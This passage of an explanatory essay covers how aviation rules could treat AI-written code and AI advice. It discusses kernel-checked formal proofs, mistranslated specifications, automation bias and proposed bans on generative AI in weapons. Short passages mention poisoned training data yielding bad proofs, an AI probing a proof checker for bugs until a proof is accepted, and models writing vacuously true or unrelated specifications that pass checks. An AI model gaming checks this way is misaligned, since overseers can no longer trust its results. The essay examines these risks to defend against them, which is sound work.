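If a language model writes the code for the Level A altitude warning and nobody verifies it, the model must be qualified to TQL-1. That is about as demanding as Level A itself, and no current language model could plausibly meet it. If the engineers put the code through all the usual reviews, tests and coverage measurements, the model needs no qualification, because DO-178C assumes that programmers make mistakes. The model might write different code if run again, but the saved version the engineers checked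 doesn't change.

Developers could most easily go wrong by failing to keep the tests independent of the code. If the same model writes both, it may misread the requirement in the same way each time, and the faulty code will pass.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Checking can go beyond testing to formal proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a few weeks. People had rarely attempted such proofs for ordinary software because they took years of expert work. Verifying the best-known example, the seL4 operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years, even though it has only about 8,700 lines of code.

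The project started from *fuzz tests*, which run a library on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers turned the outcome each test expects into a mathematical statement that the compiled program finishes normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing alone can't rule out a crash, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits and they can't all be tried.

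Claude then wrote the proofs in the language of Rocq, a program for checking mathematical arguments. Rocq's core, called the *kernel*, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude produced a billion lines of Rocq for the project. The kernel checks these lines, so nobody has to read them.

Checking proofs with the kernel gets around all three obstacles to certifying the model. Claude may write a different proof on every run, but any proof the kernel accepts is sufficient. Planted text in the training data might make Claude write bad proofs, but the kernel should reject them. The kernel doesn't need access to Claude's weights, so the check works the same whether the model is open or hosted.

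Assurance then depends on the checker and the statement it checks. An aircraft developer who wanted such proofs to replace some of the required tests would have to qualify the checker, probably at TQL-4 for Level A software. The checker is far smaller than a language model and behaves predictably, but it can still have faults. Sozeau and colleagues (2020), in *Coq Coq Correct!*, reported that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, as Rocq was then called. An AI that tries thousands of ways to get a proof accepted might trigger such a bug, so a developer would be wise to run the proofs through a second, independently written checker.

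*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the code behind the messaging app Signal. People still have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines that the proofs rest on, which describe the security properties and the behaviour of the processor. Reviewing those lines is a serious job, but there are about 250 times fewer of them than lines of proof.

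Both projects proved properties of compiled code, which helps with Level A, where developers have to account for instructions the compiler added. But the Anthropic proofs assume a single-threaded program on a simplified model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. An aircraft developer would have to show that the real computer behaves like this simplified model.

### Proving the wrong thing

The proofs for the 123 libraries rule out certain failures in certain parts of each library, but EconoTimes notes that they don't show the libraries have no other bugs. A program can run without crashing and still be wrong, as when an altitude warning comes on at 400 feet instead of 500. Proving that the warning works would again take a high-level requirement that specifies when it should come on.

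When an AI also writes the formal statement to be proved, it can change the meaning of the original claim. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to translate into formal language the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model specified that x had to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal version was true by default, and a checker would accept a proof of it.

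Tolmach and Klaus also cite an AI agent whose formal statements were valid code 89.5% of the time but had the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. In another case, Claude had to describe how a particular database program keeps its copies in agreement. It produced essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with the actual program. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing how hard this is, but their examples are specific enough for others to check.

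The remedy is to have people approve the statement before the AI starts on the proof, as in the Signal project. A translation program with fixed rules can also derive the mathematical description from the code, so no AI has to interpret the code. Neither step guarantees that the requirement is right, but an error in a short statement is easier to find than an error in a million lines of proof.

### People as the checker

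No proof checker like Rocq exists for advice written in prose, so developers usually make a person the final check. EASA told the September conference that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people may trust a system's outputs too much or too little. It suggests that authorities ask whether the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

Several experiments support the worry that people trust AI systems too much. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

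Training people to use AI doesn't necessarily prevent this. Qazi and colleagues (2025) had 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, after 20 hours of teaching about AI. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. Both studies are small, and the advice in them was wrong much more often than a good assistant's would be. Rarer errors might be even harder to catch, because the reviewer gets used to correct answers.

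Pilots can also trust automated warnings too much. In a simulator study by Mosier and colleagues (1998), an automated system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although their other instruments showed nothing wrong.

These results limit how much credit an applicant can claim for the crew catching errors. If a language model gives one wrong answer in 1,000 and the pilot notices half of the errors, one answer in 2,000 is an error the pilot misses. To reach one in 100,000, the pilot would have to notice 99% of errors, which is well above the rate the experiments suggest.

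Human review is a more convincing safeguard on the ground than in flight. An engineer checking code written by a model has several days to compare it with the requirement and the test results, whereas a pilot with an engine fire has seconds to judge an assistant's suggestion and may have no other information. Designers can help the pilot judge it by showing the instrument readings next to the suggestion, or by asking for the pilot's own diagnosis first, though an emergency may not leave time for the second option.

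### The case for prohibition

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks that for some uses no safeguard is good enough. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she calls on governments and other organisations to prohibit using generative AI to "control, direct, guide or govern any weapon", whether it runs on the weapon or remotely. She argues that the technology is inherently unreliable and doesn't belong where mistakes could kill people. The ban would last until researchers can model and predict *hallucinations*, the false statements that these models present as fact. Dai and colleagues quote her as writing, more broadly, that generative AI is "simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems".

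HCSS's *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch think tank, shares her view of the technology, which it calls immature and brittle. In GCSP's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), a later paper for a Geneva security institute, Cummings compares AI-enabled weapons with driverless cars, which also misread their surroundings and handle uncertainty badly. She again finds generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons. For AI-enabled weapons in general, however, she prefers strict testing and governance to outright bans because AI has so many civilian uses.

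The opposing argument is that engineers don't need to predict every failure of a component if they can limit the effects. Nobody can predict exactly when a valve will stick, so designers add a second valve. Dai and colleagues accept Cummings's criticism of models that act without limits, but they would still let such models make proposals within hard constraints, with continuous monitoring and a fallback. They would give a system more freedom only where each safeguard has a measurable indicator, a response decided in advance and a named person responsible for it.

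The case for bounded use is stronger for the cargo aircraft's descent. Cummings's condition would require developers to predict the model's errors even though the monitor makes most of them harmless, a requirement that aviation rules don't place on other unreliable parts.

Weapons are a much harder case. A monitor can enforce numerical limits, such as the area in which a drone may fire and the time when its mission ends. It can't easily determine whether a truck inside that area is carrying soldiers or patients, because it would have to recognise the target at least as well as the model does. Holding fire is a simple fallback for an attack, but it isn't safe for a ship defending itself against a missile.

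Commanders might instead use the model only to suggest targets and have an officer approve each one. Cummings's proposal would prohibit this too if the suggestions direct the weapon, and the experiments on over-reliance support her. An officer who knows a target mainly from the system's description and has little time to decide is in much the same position as the pilots who shut down a working engine.
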